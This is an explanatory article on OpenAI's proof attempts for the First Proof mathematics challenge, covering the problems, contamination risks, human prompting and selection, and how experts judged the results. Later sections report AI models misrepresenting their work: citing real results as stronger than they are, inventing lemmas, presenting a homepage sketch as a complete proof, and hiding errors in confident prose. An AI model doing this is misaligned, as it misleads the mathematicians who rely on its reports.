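# OpenAI's proof attempts for the First Proof mathematics challenge

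## What was the First Proof challenge?

In February 2026, OpenAI published attempted proofs for all ten problems in a mathematics challenge called First Proof. Mathematicians who read the attempts judged five correct.

First Proof is a project that tests AI systems on research problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) posed ten such problems on 5 February 2026. The team encrypted its own proofs the same day, invited anyone to try AI systems on the problems, and released the proofs late on 13 February, Pacific time. The team has since run two more rounds, so this one is now called the "first batch". According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), five of the company's attempts, on problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, have a high chance of being correct.

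### The team and its reasons

The eleven mathematicians are Mohammed Abouzaid (Stanford), Andrew Blumberg (Columbia), Martin Hairer (EPFL and Imperial College London), Joe Kileel and Rachel Ward (both University of Texas at Austin), Tamara Kolda (MathSci.ai), Paul Nelson (Aarhus), Daniel Spielman (Yale), Nikhil Srivastava (Berkeley), Shmuel Weinberger (Chicago) and Lauren Williams (Harvard). Hairer holds a Fields Medal. Everyone except Ward supplied one problem, often from joint work with people outside the team. They met to organise the project in early December 2025, report receiving no funding to design it, and agreed not to work for or advise AI companies while contributing to it. The name comes from baking, where the first proof is the stage when the whole batch of dough ferments together before the baker divides it into loaves. The team saw its ten problems as a similar preliminary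 stage.

The organizers of First Proof complained that nobody knew how well AI systems could do research mathematics without an expert guiding them. Most benchmarks used contest questions, which are very different from the problems researchers work on. Those closer to research had other limits. FrontierMath, an OpenAI-funded collection of several hundred hard problems, requires answers in the form of a number or a formula so that a computer can mark them, and nearly all of its problems are private. IMProofBench requires proofs, but its problems are also private, so outsiders cannot see what the systems were tested on.

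Announcements from AI companies were no substitute. Spielman complained to Howlett (2026), in *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI*, that company employees write almost all the papers about using language models for mathematics: "It comes across as a bit of an advertisement." Howlett also mentions a proof from the start-up Axiom Math that turned out to be a literature search result passed off as new. The team also had a more practical motive: its members had tried using language models to help prove lemmas, and the help had tended to go wrong, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

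A lemma is a statement that a mathematician proves on the way to a larger theorem. It can be hard, but it seldom gets its own paper. Spielman, for example, proved Problem 6 about a decade ago while working with Yin Tat Lee and Richard Peng on fast methods for solving certain linear systems. They left it out of their paper because the main results did not need it. Problem 8 grew out of a short motivating discussion in one of Abouzaid's papers. Some of the other problems were more significant than the word "lemma" suggests. Problem 4 was a conjecture of the mathematician Dimitri Shlyakhtenko before Srivastava and two co-authors proved it, and OpenAI says at least a couple of the problems were open for years.

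Each problem had to have a human proof of roughly five pages or less. The team set that limit because of what public AI systems could handle at the time, and accepted that many of the ten results would not be important enough to publish alone. The team judged the main theorems that these results help prove to be beyond those systems.

Abouzaid and colleagues divide mathematical research into choosing the questions, developing the theories and definitions in which to pose them, and finding and proving the answers. Because its problems are lemmas, First Proof tests only the last of these. They illustrate the importance of the earlier stages with the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman could prove only because William Thurston had found a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented an equation-driven process for deforming them. An AI system working on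 a First Proof problem starts after all such work is over. Somebody has already isolated the statement, found that it matters to a larger argument, and disclosed that a proof of about five pages exists. Knowing that such a proof exists is a real hint, which a researcher facing an open question does not get.

### The ten problems

The team's paper names nine fields for the ten problems. Problem 4 does not obviously belong to any of them, so the table gives its subject instead. The table simplifies the questions, and its answers come from the solutions the team released on 13 February.

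| No. | Problem author | Field | Question | True answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Martin Hairer | Stochastic analysis | The Φ⁴₃ measure is a probability distribution on random fields, taken from quantum field theory. After adding a fixed smooth, nonzero function to every field, do the same events still have probability zero? | No |
| 2 | Paul Nelson | Representation theory | Given a representation of the matrix group GL(n+1) over a non-archimedean local field (such as the p-adic numbers), is there one function W that makes a certain integral finite and nonzero for every representation of GL(n), with a suitable partner function for each? | Yes |
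| 3 | Lauren Williams | Algebraic combinatorics | Is there a nontrivial random process whose long-run probabilities are ratios of two known families of polynomials (interpolation ASEP and interpolation Macdonald polynomials)? | Yes |
| 4 | Nikhil Srivastava | Real-rooted polynomials | Let Φ measure how tightly a polynomial's real roots crowd together. When one combines two polynomials by "finite free convolution", is 1/Φ of the result at least the sum of the two original values of 1/Φ? | Yes |
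| 5 | Andrew Blumberg | Algebraic topology | For objects called G-spectra, which carry the symmetries of a finite group G, how do the "geometric fixed points" determine a kind of connectivity called slice connectivity? | A theorem to state and prove |
| 6 | Daniel Spielman | Spectral graph theory | A set of vertices is ε-light if the edges inside it make up at most a fraction ε of the graph, in a sense defined by matrices. Does every graph on n vertices have an ε-light set of at least cεn vertices, for one fixed c > 0? | Yes; c = 1/42 works |
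| 7 | Shmuel Weinberger | Lattices in Lie groups | Can a uniform lattice (a kind of discrete symmetry group) with an element of order 2 be the fundamental group of a closed manifold whose universal cover has the rational homology of a point? | No |
| 8 | Mohammed Abouzaid | Symplectic geometry | A surface in four-dimensional space consists of flat "Lagrangian" faces, four of them at every corner. Can one always smooth it and keep it Lagrangian? | Yes |
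| 9 | Joe Kileel | Tensor analysis | Form all 4×4 determinants from the rows of n generic 3×4 matrices, and rescale them block by block. Can polynomial equations of fixed degree, the same for every choice of matrices, detect exactly when the scaling factors split into a simple product? | Yes |
| 10 | Tamara Kolda | Numerical linear algebra | How can one efficiently solve a large linear system that arises in fitting a model to a data array with missing entries? | A method, with its cost analysis |

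Eight of the ten problems are yes-or-no questions. Someone who always answered "yes" would get six of them right, so an answer counts for very little without a proof. Problem 5 gives the solver less guidance, since one has to find the right theorem before proving it. Problem 10 asks for an algorithm, an explanation of why it works and a count of the operations it needs, and several different answers could be acceptable.

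Much of the problems' difficulty comes from small phrases in their statements. In problem 3, the word "nontrivial" excludes a standard recipe, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which turns any formula for probabilities into a random process with those long-run probabilities by using the formula to set the process's rates. Williams ruled this out by requiring that the rates not be described using the polynomials in question. In problem 2, a single W must work for every representation of the smaller group. If W may change with the representation, the problem is much easier and its solution is well known. Kolda's problem doesn't allow any computation as large as the full data array, which rules out the obvious methods. An attempt that overlooks one of these conditions can be entirely sound mathematics and still not answer the question, and only a reader who knows the field would notice.

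### Why the answers had to be unpublished

AI systems learn from enormous amounts of text, including much of the mathematical literature, and many can also search the web. If the solution to a test problem is in the training data or online, a correct answer may show only that the system remembered or found it. This problem is called data contamination. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe it as a spectrum, an idea they take from the mathematician Terence Tao. At one end, the model reproduces a solution from its training data. Towards the other end, it applies or recombines known results and techniques, which may be legitimate research. They add that it can be hard to say where a given solution lies.

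First Proof was designed to prevent AI systems from simply reproducing existing solutions. The team used only problems whose answers had never appeared on the internet, in talks or in any public forum, so it could let the systems search the web freely, as a working mathematician would. But each set of problems works only once, because publication puts the questions and answers into the next models' training data.

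The protection was good but incomplete, and the team itself disclosed most of the gaps. A note with a very short sketch of the proof for problem 1 had been on Hairer's homepage for some time, and OpenAI's public model GPT-5.2 Pro found it and cited it as if it held a complete proof. Problem 9 is a fourth-order version of a theorem that Kileel had published with two co-authors in 2024. After seeing an AI solution to problem 10, Kolda searched and found its main idea in a 2016 preprint. The human proof for problem 5 closely follows the outline of an earlier paper by Michael Hill and Carolyn Yarnall. None of these sources contains a finished answer to the question as posed. Still, problems 5, 9 and 10 are three of the five on which mathematicians accepted OpenAI's attempts, and on those three a system had more to start from than the word "unpublished" suggests. In its comments on problems 4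 and 6, the team mentions no published work that comes this close to an answer.

The team's own preparations could also have leaked questions. Over a few weeks, its members tried about twenty candidate questions on models from Google and OpenAI, partly to find the limits of the models' abilities. They dropped any question for which a model found an existing answer they had not known about. They also checked that a model could restate each question from a one-page description, and they switched off the setting that lets the companies train on users' chats. Google still keeps such chats for three days and OpenAI for thirty, and the team read the terms of service as allowing both companies to keep some of them longer. OpenAI's servers therefore probably held some of the questions before the public saw them. The exposure was limited, since the team kept its proofs private throughout and there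 is no sign that anyone at OpenAI looked at the questions.

### What counted as a solution

In the FAQ on its website, the team wrote that an AI model has answered a question if it can produce, "in an autonomous way", a proof that meets the standards of rigour and scholarship in the mathematical literature. The model may not rely on a human for any mathematical idea or content, or for help in isolating the core of the problem. Telling the model which step is hard therefore breaks the condition, even without suggesting how to do it. Scholarship also requires precise citations, so a proof that relies on a result "well known to experts", or on a paper that does not contain the claimed theorem, falls short even if its conclusion is true.

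Nobody enforced this definition. Abouzaid and colleagues wrote at the outset that their list "should not be considered a benchmark in its current form". Ten questions were too few, and the team could not easily write more because it estimated that a typical mathematician comes across only a few suitable ones a year. The list also had no formal grading scheme. A correct proof may differ from the author's, and a question may have several valid counterexamples, so an expert has to read each attempt on its own terms. Abouzaid told Scientific American, "Our goal was to get feedback." The team hoped to learn from the responses how to prompt the AI systems, what form answers should take and how to grade them. It asked participants to "ideally" share complete transcripts of their exchanges with the systems.

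Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *First Proof Second Batch* that participants ran their own tests in February, and that the team did not verify that the AI systems had worked autonomously or grade the solutions. Judgments of correctness relied on informal consensus among mathematicians who discussed the attempts on a public Zulip forum. The team published comments with its answers, but these concern its own trials of public models, which solved two of the ten problems by Kolda's count in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*. Only the later batches had independent referees and tests run by the team. By October 2026 the best system was solving nine problems out of ten, as First Proof (2026) reported.

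So there is no official score for OpenAI's attempts, or for anyone else's in the first batch. The timing favours OpenAI, which shared its attempts at midnight Pacific time at the start of 14 February, too soon after the release of the human proofs for anyone to have made real use of them. It is harder to judge whether the attempts were autonomous in the FAQ's sense, and the evidence for that is mostly OpenAI's own description of how it worked.

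## How did OpenAI produce its ten attempts?

For about a week, OpenAI staff gave the problems to an internal language model that the company was still training, read its answers, and tried again. Most of the ten attempts came from this model. OpenAI says the model worked "with limited human supervision". Critics replied that even limited supervision can break First Proof's condition that the AI work autonomously.

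### The sprint

James R. Lee, an OpenAI researcher, says that rigour was a primary focus of the model's training. The goal was a model that could think continuously for many hours and remain highly confident in its conclusions. Rigour matters in long proofs because one bad step can ruin them. If a model got each step right 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would finish a 100-step proof without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

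The problems came out on Thursday 5 February. In The Transcript Desk's interview *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, recalled that the challenge arrived without warning and that Lee, who was in charge of training the model, began prompting it by hand. The model solved problems 9 and 10 over the first weekend. As training continued, staff tried newer versions on the problems. OpenAI estimated that the model then solved at least three more, including problem 6 and, two days later, problem 4. Lee said those two were especially pleasing because many of the staff knew the fields.

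Lee took the sequence as a sign that training was working: "It's pretty incredible to watch a model get tangibly smarter day by day." That may be right, but an unchanged model could have produced a similar sequence. If it had a 20% chance of solving a given problem on each independent try, one try a day for six days would give it a 74% chance of solving the problem at least once, and the first success would often come late in the week. The staff were also learning which approaches looked promising. To tell the effect of training from the effect of more tries, OpenAI would have to run the first weekend's version and the last version equally often, with the same prompts. Its account of the week includes no such comparison.

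Pachocki's recollections are hard to use as evidence. He said he had seen the model come up with ideas in about an hour that he would have been proud to find in a week or two. He also said that one of the problems came from the area of his doctorate, and that for at least one problem the model's proof was "quite a bit shorter than the intended one". He did not say which problems he meant, and his remark about speed was about ideas, which can be far from finished proofs.

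### The published document

OpenAI posted all ten attempts in one document one minute after the deadline, too soon to borrow from the human proofs. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives the deadline as 11:59 pm Pacific time on 13 February. Feng and colleagues, who ran Google DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia on the same problems, could not publish until later, so they emailed their solutions to the First Proof team at 11:07 pm on the 13th to establish when they had finished. Abouzaid later confirmed publicly that those solutions existed before the deadline.

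OpenAI posted all ten attempts, including those it had little confidence in, which let outsiders study the failures as well as the successes. But the document gives only one attempt per problem, and for some problems OpenAI had discarded several others.

On 20 February OpenAI released an updated version with a new appendix of prompt patterns and examples. The company said these "aim to simulate our manual interactions with the models", so they are reconstructions of the exchanges rather than logs. According to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*, the researchers had not kept clear records of the transcripts. They now believed that a simple prompting strategy could produce similar results without human intervention, but they had tested it on only one of the proofs.

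That test addresses the right question, because if a fixed set of prompts leads the model to the same proofs, what people typed during the sprint matters less. But one proof is weak evidence, and the researchers devised the strategy after seeing which attempts worked and days after the human solutions became public. A prompt written with that knowledge can steer the model towards a successful approach without stating it. A convincing test would use prompts fixed in advance on problems that nobody at the company had seen.

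### What people added

OpenAI disclosed four kinds of human involvement. It said they applied to "some attempts" or "some problems" without specifying which, so its statement does not establish that any particular attempt was made without human help.

Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising in an earlier attempt. This can help a great deal even when every idea comes from the model. Suppose the model picks the right approach to a proof 10% of the time and, when it does, completes the proof 30% of the time. A fresh attempt then succeeds 3% of the time. If someone notices the right approach in a failed attempt and tells the model to use it, each new attempt succeeds 30% of the time. The person has added no new mathematics, but judging which approach deserves more work can be a large part of solving a research problem.

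Others working on the problems also thought repeated prompting would matter. Abouzaid and colleagues did not go back and forth with the models in their own trials because they wanted a clear protocol, but they expected that doing so would get better answers. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos drew the lesson "One prompt isn't enough" from their own attempt at the challenge. They believed, pending checks, that AI had solved problems 3 and 10 in that attempt.

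For some attempts, OpenAI asked the model to expand or clarify parts of a proof after experts had commented on it. The company says this was to make the reasoning easier to verify. Such a request changes only the presentation if the proof is already sound, but it may lead the model to fill a gap if there is one. The First Proof team's trials of public models on problem 8 suggest how this could happen. The best two answers correctly smoothed the surface near each corner, but made errors in joining the local pieces together. Abouzaid thought the errors could be repaired with a lot of computation. A reader who asked "Why do these pieces fit together?" would direct the model to the one place where the proof failed, without supplying any mathematics. If the model then made the repair, it would get credit for a proof it hadn't written unprompted.

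OpenAI's attempt at Problem 5, one of the five it still considers likely correct, may really have needed expansion. In the team's trials, the best public-model answers stated essentially the right theorem but sketched or slightly garbled some details of the proof. It is unknown whether OpenAI's model started from a similar draft.

OpenAI also passed text back and forth between the internal model and ChatGPT "for verification, formatting, and style". Of these, only verification can make a proof more correct. A second model may catch an error that the first one missed, and the first can then fix it. Programmers often automate this loop in a harness, which is code that calls models repeatedly to draft, check and revise. Aletheia works this way, and at its final checking prompt it rejected one candidate proof and sent two others back for revision. When a person only copies the messages across,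 the mathematics still comes from AI, although from two models instead of one. But a person who copies messages can also decide which objections to pass on and when to stop.

Finally, for some problems OpenAI presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgement. This can raise a score substantially. Suppose a model proves a given theorem in 30% of its tries, each independent of the others. The chance that four tries all fail is 0.7⁴, or about 24%, so an expert who can recognise a correct proof will have one to present 76% of the time. Picking one of the four at random would yield a correct proof only 30% of the time, so the whole gain comes from the expert's ability to tell good proofs from bad. Over ten such problems, the expected score rises from 3 to 7.6 without any improvement in the model.

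Real gains are usually smaller, partly because tries by the same model are seldom independent. A model that misreads a question once is likely to misread it again. Experts can also misjudge an attempt, as OpenAI did when it initially believed that its attempt at problem 2 was probably right. The gain was modest when Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on two base models. By the majority judgement of their experts, one version solved four problems and the other solved five, while taking the better answer to each problem gave six. The First Proof team's own trials also involved some selection. The team gave two wordings of each question to two public models and commented on the best answers. On problem 9, the best answer was essentially correct, while some others wrongly claimed that no suitable equations exist.

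Mathematicians who use these systems will also run them several times and keep what works, so selection gives a fair measure of how useful the system is to an expert. But it is a poor measure of what the system can do alone unless the system can identify its own correct proofs, which OpenAI's could not do reliably. Pachocki said in the interview that the company now has to seek out specialists to learn whether particular proofs are correct.

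### Were the attempts autonomous?

The most serious evidence that OpenAI's attempts fell short of First Proof's criterion concerns problem 6. *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), a roundup of AI research news from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, quotes a prompt for the problem that begins "Try using a BSS barrier type argument." It also includes a warning that the model will have to think hard about the setup and the inductive framework.

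BSS stands for Joshua Batson, Daniel Spielman and Nikhil Srivastava, who invented the technique to approximate a large graph by one with far fewer edges. Their proof builds an object one piece at a time, and at every step it keeps the eigenvalues of a matrix (numbers that measure how strongly the matrix stretches space in different directions) on the safe side of a moving barrier. Naming this method in the prompt rules out many other approaches. The criterion forbids help in isolating the core of a problem, and the rest of the prompt looks very much like such help because it tells the model where the difficulty lies. Anthropic concluded that the hint meaningfully narrows the search, and that solving a problem differs greatly from executing a strategy supplied by someone else.

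In OpenAI's defense, a specialist could guess the hint without being able to prove the theorem, since problem 6 concerns matrices attached to graphs and both Spielman and Srivastava belong to the First Proof team. Setting up the induction and making it work would still be most of the proof. The idea may also have been the model's own. OpenAI said that it suggested retrying strategies from earlier attempts, and a barrier argument could have been one of those. In that case, the person only chose among the model's ideas. Anthropic does not report what came before the prompt, or whether staff used the prompt during the sprint or OpenAI wrote it as an example to simulate the sprint.

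In his introduction to Kolda's guest post, *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, the Columbia mathematician Michael Harris called even the retry suggestions "strictly against the rules of the project". He relied on Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, which summarized the rules as disallowing human mathematical input "or prodding". The team's own wording bars ideas, content and help in finding the core, but does not mention prodding. Harris's objection is strong if staff named a technique that the model had not proposed, or told it which of its ideas was key, but much weaker if they only asked it to try again.

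Lauren Williams, who contributed problem 3, raised a more general difficulty with submissions that mixed human and AI work. Once people are involved, she asked Scientific American, "how do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?" This is hard even if nobody cheats. When an expert asks a question about a draft and the AI responds with a better one, the improvement depends on both the question and the answer, and there is no natural way to divide the credit. OpenAI said that an academic department with the right specialists could conceivably solve many of the problems in a week, so experts might have been able to contribute a good deal in the time available.

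Feng and colleagues think a result might still count as autonomous if a reviewer asks for clarification of a technical point and the AI makes the argument more rigorous, since referees often ask human authors such questions. They would require that the full transcript be available and that observers agree the human side contains no mathematical ideas. They also concede that on problems this hard, only an expert would know which points to ask about. This exposes a tension in First Proof's own documents. The criterion forbids human mathematics, which a neutral question can avoid, but the team wrote in its paper that it wanted to learn what AI systems can do "without an expert in the loop", and an expert who asks neutral questions is still in the loop.

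The rules are also unclear about whether people may choose among an AI's attempts. Feng and colleagues did not read them as forbidding it, although they considered it a "potentially huge performance advantage" unrelated to the AI's ability. They admitted using their own expertise to choose a preferred answer for each problem. Otherwise they kept people out of generating the solutions, and did not even ask the system to explain points they didn't understand.

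OpenAI called the work a "fast sprint" and said the process was "not as clean as we would like". It did not claim to have run a controlled test. In a social media post quoted in The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026), Pachocki wrote that the methodology "leaves a lot to be desired". He also said the week's work consisted "mostly" of querying one of the models in training, so other models may have been used. The First Proof team had not required any testing procedure, but it had published its criterion for a solution. OpenAI's disclosures are too general to show that the attempts met that criterion.

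The doubt about human help matters less for problems 9 and 10, because public models produced correct or essentially correct answers to both in the team's trials, from a single prompt with no hint about the method. AI systems could therefore solve those two without human mathematics, whatever happened at OpenAI. For problem 6, the quoted hint is evidence of human help. Problem 4 has no comparable public record of suggestions, but many of the staff knew its field and were well placed to offer useful ones. For problem 5, the answer depends mostly on how much the model wrote before anyone asked it to expand.

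Full transcripts would settle much of this by showing how many times the model tried each problem, what the experts asked, which errors ChatGPT caught, and whether the model had searched the web. Without the number of tries, nobody can infer the model's success rate on a single attempt from OpenAI's results. If the researchers kept no clear records, some of these facts may be permanently lost. For problem 6, a saved exchange could show whether the model proposed a barrier argument before any person mentioned one. If it did, the most damaging hint only repeated the model's own idea.

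## Who checked the attempts, and what did they conclude?

Five of OpenAI's ten attempts, those on problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, are usually judged correct. This judgment is based on the opinions of experts whom OpenAI consulted but has not named, and on discussion among mathematicians on a public forum. The problem authors knew the answers best, but none is known to have publicly assessed OpenAI's attempt at their own problem.

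### From six to five

OpenAI's *First Proof?*, published on 14 February 2026, contains the ten attempts but does not rank them. Jakub Pachocki assessed them in a social media post the same day. The Sociable quoted him as writing that, "based on feedback from experts", at least six attempts, on problems 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, had a high chance of being correct. He added that "some further ones look promising", without naming them.

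Within days, Scientific American reported that mathematicians had pointed to potential holes in at least one of the six attempts. The magazine did not identify which one, and it warned that experts would need days to vet the submissions properly.

On 20 February OpenAI reduced the list to "at least five" by dropping its attempt at problem 2, which it now believed was incorrect. It said several other attempts were still under review. These must be among problems 1, 3, 7 and 8, and no outcome of the review has surfaced.

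Some later coverage got the order wrong. The Sociable wrote on 6 March that Pachocki "later updated that number to six", as if OpenAI had become more confident. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* correctly reports that OpenAI first claimed six and then reduced the number to five. OpenAI's statement of 20 February shows that this order is right, because the company wrote that it had "initially believed" its attempt at problem 2 was likely correct.

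On 16 March Scientific American reported that five of OpenAI's proofs "appeared to be correct". The article does not give the problem numbers or name anyone who checked the proofs, so the figure may be little more than OpenAI's own count repeated. But two remarks in the article lend some support to the proofs of problems 4 and 6. Daniel Litt, a Toronto mathematician outside the First Proof team, estimated that the models had together solved "maybe eight" of the problems. Google's Aletheia was credited with 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and OpenAI's list adds only 4 and 6, so the total reaches eight only if both are counted. Lauren Williams, who wrote problem 3, was surprised that the OpenAI and Google systems had each solved multiple problems that the other couldn't, which also holds only if both 4 and 6 are counted.

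Neither Litt nor Williams claimed to have checked those proofs personally, and they may have been passing on what specialists told them. But their remarks suggest that nobody had refuted either proof after a month of public reading. The remarks are not evidence about OpenAI's attempts at problems 5, 9 and 10, because those problems count towards the eight whether or not the attempts are right.

In the table, "likely correct" stands for OpenAI's phrase "a high chance of being correct". The last column is based on the assumption that the five attempts Scientific American mentions are the five on OpenAI's list.

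| Problem | OpenAI on 14 February | OpenAI on 20 February | Latest known judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Not listed | Not listed | None known |
| 2 | Likely correct | Incorrect | Incorrect (OpenAI, 20 February) |
| 3 | Not listed | Not listed | None known |
| 4 | Likely correct | Likely correct | Appears correct (Scientific American, 16 March; Litt's and Williams's remarks imply the same) |
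| 5 | Likely correct | Likely correct | Appears correct (Scientific American, 16 March) |
| 6 | Likely correct | Likely correct | Appears correct (Scientific American, 16 March; Litt's and Williams's remarks imply the same) |
| 7 | Not listed | Not listed | None known |
| 8 | Not listed | Not listed | None known |
| 9 | Likely correct | Likely correct | Appears correct (Scientific American, 16 March) |
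| 10 | Likely correct | Likely correct | Appears correct (Scientific American, 16 March) |

### OpenAI's experts

In its announcement, OpenAI does not disclose who its experts were, how many of them read each attempt, whether they worked for the company, or what they were asked to judge. The criterion matters because a proof with a sketchy but repairable step can be considered right without being acceptable to a journal.

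The experts may not have been independent of the work they judged. Expert feedback prompted some of the requests that the model expand or clarify a proof, and it is also OpenAI's basis for calling five attempts likely correct. The company does not say whether the same experts gave both kinds of feedback. If they did, they were judging attempts that their own comments had helped improve, and an expert who has just received a good answer to one question may be too ready to accept the rest of the proof.

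The experts' one known mistake is on problem 2. OpenAI says it changed its mind because of "the official First Proof commentary and further community analysis", so public criticism corrected the experts' private judgement. They had presumably formed their view before they could read that commentary.

One failure in six does not show that the experts were careless. Suppose "a high chance" meant a 90% chance for each attempt, and the attempts were independent. Then the chance that all six were correct was only 53%. Likewise, the chance that the remaining five are all correct would be 59%, based on the experts' opinion alone. Public reading that finds no error should raise that figure, but how much depends on how many people read closely.

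Google's team disclosed more about its own checking. Feng and colleagues sought at least two academic mathematicians for each problem, some partly affiliated with Google, and published how many accepted each solution. They took "correct" to mean publishable after minor revisions, within the normal range of peer review. Their solution to problem 8 shows the risk of relying on a small panel. Three outside specialists in symplectic geometry accepted it before the deadline. Then a mathematician inside Google expressed reservations, the team asked more people, and the final count was five in favour and two against.

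None of the seven found an error in the argument, and most thought that parts of it were vague. They disagreed mainly about whether filling in those parts would be a "minor" revision, rather than about the mathematics. If OpenAI had asked only three readers about an attempt like this one, it could truthfully have reported that its experts were unanimous. OpenAI published neither the number of readers nor a definition of "correct", so it is unknown how many of its five would have split a larger panel.

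### The problem authors

The problem authors, Abouzaid and colleagues, published comments on AI answers from their own trials of two public models, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, which they ran on 4 and 5 February. These comments do not assess OpenAI's attempts. They posted the comments on 13 February, before OpenAI had published anything, and added them unchanged to their paper in March.

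ChatGPT's answers are easy to confuse with the attempts in OpenAI's February document because ChatGPT is also an OpenAI product. Nikhil Srivastava wrote that a sequence of steps in ChatGPT's answer to problem 4 "did not make sense to me". Daniel Spielman reported that ChatGPT could not answer problem 6 and instead offered a correct proof that the constant in the question, if it exists, is at most 1/2. The February document contains different attempts at both problems, produced by an internal model, and mathematicians have accepted them.

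The mistake can also make OpenAI look better. Public models did well on problems 9 and 10 in the same trials, and Tamara Kolda thought the best answer to problem 10 was better than her own solution because it needed less computation. These results make it more believable that a stronger model would solve both problems, but its proofs could contain errors that the public models' answers did not.

Problem 2 is the only one for which the commentary has demonstrably affected the judgement of an OpenAI attempt. Paul Nelson traced the error in ChatGPT's best answer to a supposedly standard result about a special function called a Howe vector, and OpenAI's attempt also relies on a Howe vector. Readers of OpenAI's attempt learned from his comment where to look, although he had not been writing about that attempt.

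The problem authors' public comments on the outside attempts are much more general. Williams told Scientific American in March, "We were quite impressed with how the AI models did." She described the problems as at the forefront of what AI models can solve, "perhaps together with experts", which leaves open the question of human help. She did not discuss OpenAI's attempt at her own problem.

In February, Mohammed Abouzaid, who wrote problem 8, told Scientific American that the correct AI solutions he had seen "have the flavor of 19th-century mathematics", whereas mathematicians were trying to build the mathematics of the 21st century. He evidently accepted some AI proofs as correct, but the article does not record which ones or whose. He also said the team had not expected AI companies to put so much work into the challenge.

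Kolda wrote her guest post, *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, after OpenAI had published its attempts. She assesses the public models' answers to problem 10 and notes that companies and individuals had shared attempts, some of them mixing AI and human work, but she gives no opinion on OpenAI's. In an interview for Columbia News' *Could AI Supplant a Mathematician?*, Andrew Blumberg, who wrote problem 5, described the project's purpose as "understanding in an honest way what these things can do". His remark does not address whether OpenAI's theorem and proof for problem 5 are right.

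No remark about OpenAI's attempts, even a general one, has surfaced from Martin Hairer, Nelson, Srivastava, Spielman, Shmuel Weinberger or Joe Kileel. Any of the ten may have given a judgement on the Zulip forum that later accounts didn't repeat. Spielman's and Srivastava's judgements would be especially valuable because theirs are the two problems on which the public models produced nothing comparable to OpenAI's attempts.

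### The Zulip forum

Mathematicians discussed the first batch in a channel called "first-proof" on the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics's site on Zulip, chat software that sorts messages into named topics. They opened separate topics for particular attempts so that someone who knew only one field could go straight to the relevant proof. Feng and colleagues cite another topic, on mathematical standards, for the First Proof team's view of what a solution had to achieve.

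Discussion on the forum was the closest thing to formal refereeing in the first batch. In their June paper on the second batch, Abouzaid and colleagues compare the two rounds and describe the first round's grading process as "Informal Zulip discussion" and its basis for correctness as "Informal community consensus".

An open forum is good at finding errors because anyone can join in and one clear objection is enough to refute a proof. This forum also had advantages over OpenAI's private panel, because readers did not need an invitation from the company and could compare an attempt with the human solution and the problem author's comments.

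Consensus that a proof is correct is harder to interpret, because a proof that nobody has faulted may have passed several careful readings or had none. Nobody was responsible for finding a specialist to check each attempt, and some of the problems are in fields where few people are qualified to judge. A journal editor who receives no reports knows that no one has refereed the paper, but people reading a forum can mistake silence for agreement. This matters most for problems 1, 3, 7 and 8, where the lack of a known verdict should not count as evidence either way.

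### Why the attempts were hard to check

Abouzaid told Scientific American in March that the first round had taught the team how hard it can be to tell whether an AI proof is right. Part of the difficulty is that AI systems make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes. Abouzaid found that a referee can't assume an AI system that handles advanced concepts fluently also has the basic ones right, as is usually safe with a human author. He said of some errors that one would almost say no human "who would know what all these words mean" could have made them.

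Abouzaid, who set problem 8, could tell in advance that the public models' best answers to it had to contain a gap, because they never discussed whether the choices made at the corners were compatible with those made along the edges. He still had to read carefully to find the error in one of them, which was in the third step of the main proof. The model had asserted that one can choose disjoint neighbourhoods of the edges and of the corners, but every edge ends at a corner, so the two neighbourhoods must overlap. Anyone who works in geometry would recognise the claim as false if it were stated on its own, but it was harder to spot in the middle of a technical construction.

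Litt said that errors in AI proofs are slow to find because the systems cite real results as if they were stronger than they are, and bury crucial mistakes deep inside tedious calculations. "Students make errors, but they're definitely not trying to make errors," he said, and he called the models "not very honest". Whether or not the models intend anything, their errors are hard to spot because they are written as confidently as everything else. A student who is unsure of a step usually writes it less confidently, which shows the reader where to look.

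Overstated citations are harder to check than invented ones. In his comments on problem 5, Blumberg reports answers that cited nonexistent lemmas from a well-known paper, and one that attributed the result to a paper that did not exist. A reader can catch these with a search. If the paper is real and the theorem is nearly the one required, the reader has to compare the hypotheses one by one, perhaps in several sources with different conventions.

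A line-by-line check that each step follows from the last can also miss a false premise. Hairer saw a public model start its answer to problem 1 by assuming that the Φ⁴₃ measure has the same events of probability zero as a simpler measure, the free field. This is false in three dimensions, but he wrote that the model reasoned correctly from it to its wrong conclusion.

Experts can sometimes reject a proof without checking its details. Srivastava noticed that ChatGPT's strategy for problem 4 never used the fact that the convolution in the question keeps a polynomial's roots real. The inequality is false for arbitrary polynomials, so no argument that ignores this fact can prove it. Weinberger rejected a whole family of answers to problem 7 by pointing to known examples that satisfy everything those proofs used but violate their conclusion. Passing such tests shows only that a strategy could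 work, so someone still has to check that it does before accepting the proof.

The amount of text also made checking harder. The human proofs were supposed to be about five pages long, while OpenAI's attempt at problem 8 is fourteen. Litt said that across the challenge the models had produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage" along with their correct proofs. Kolda, who deals with cases of author integrity as a vice president of the applied mathematics society SIAM, wrote of "initially plausible answers that unravel as one digs into the details" and how tempting it is to accept them at face value.

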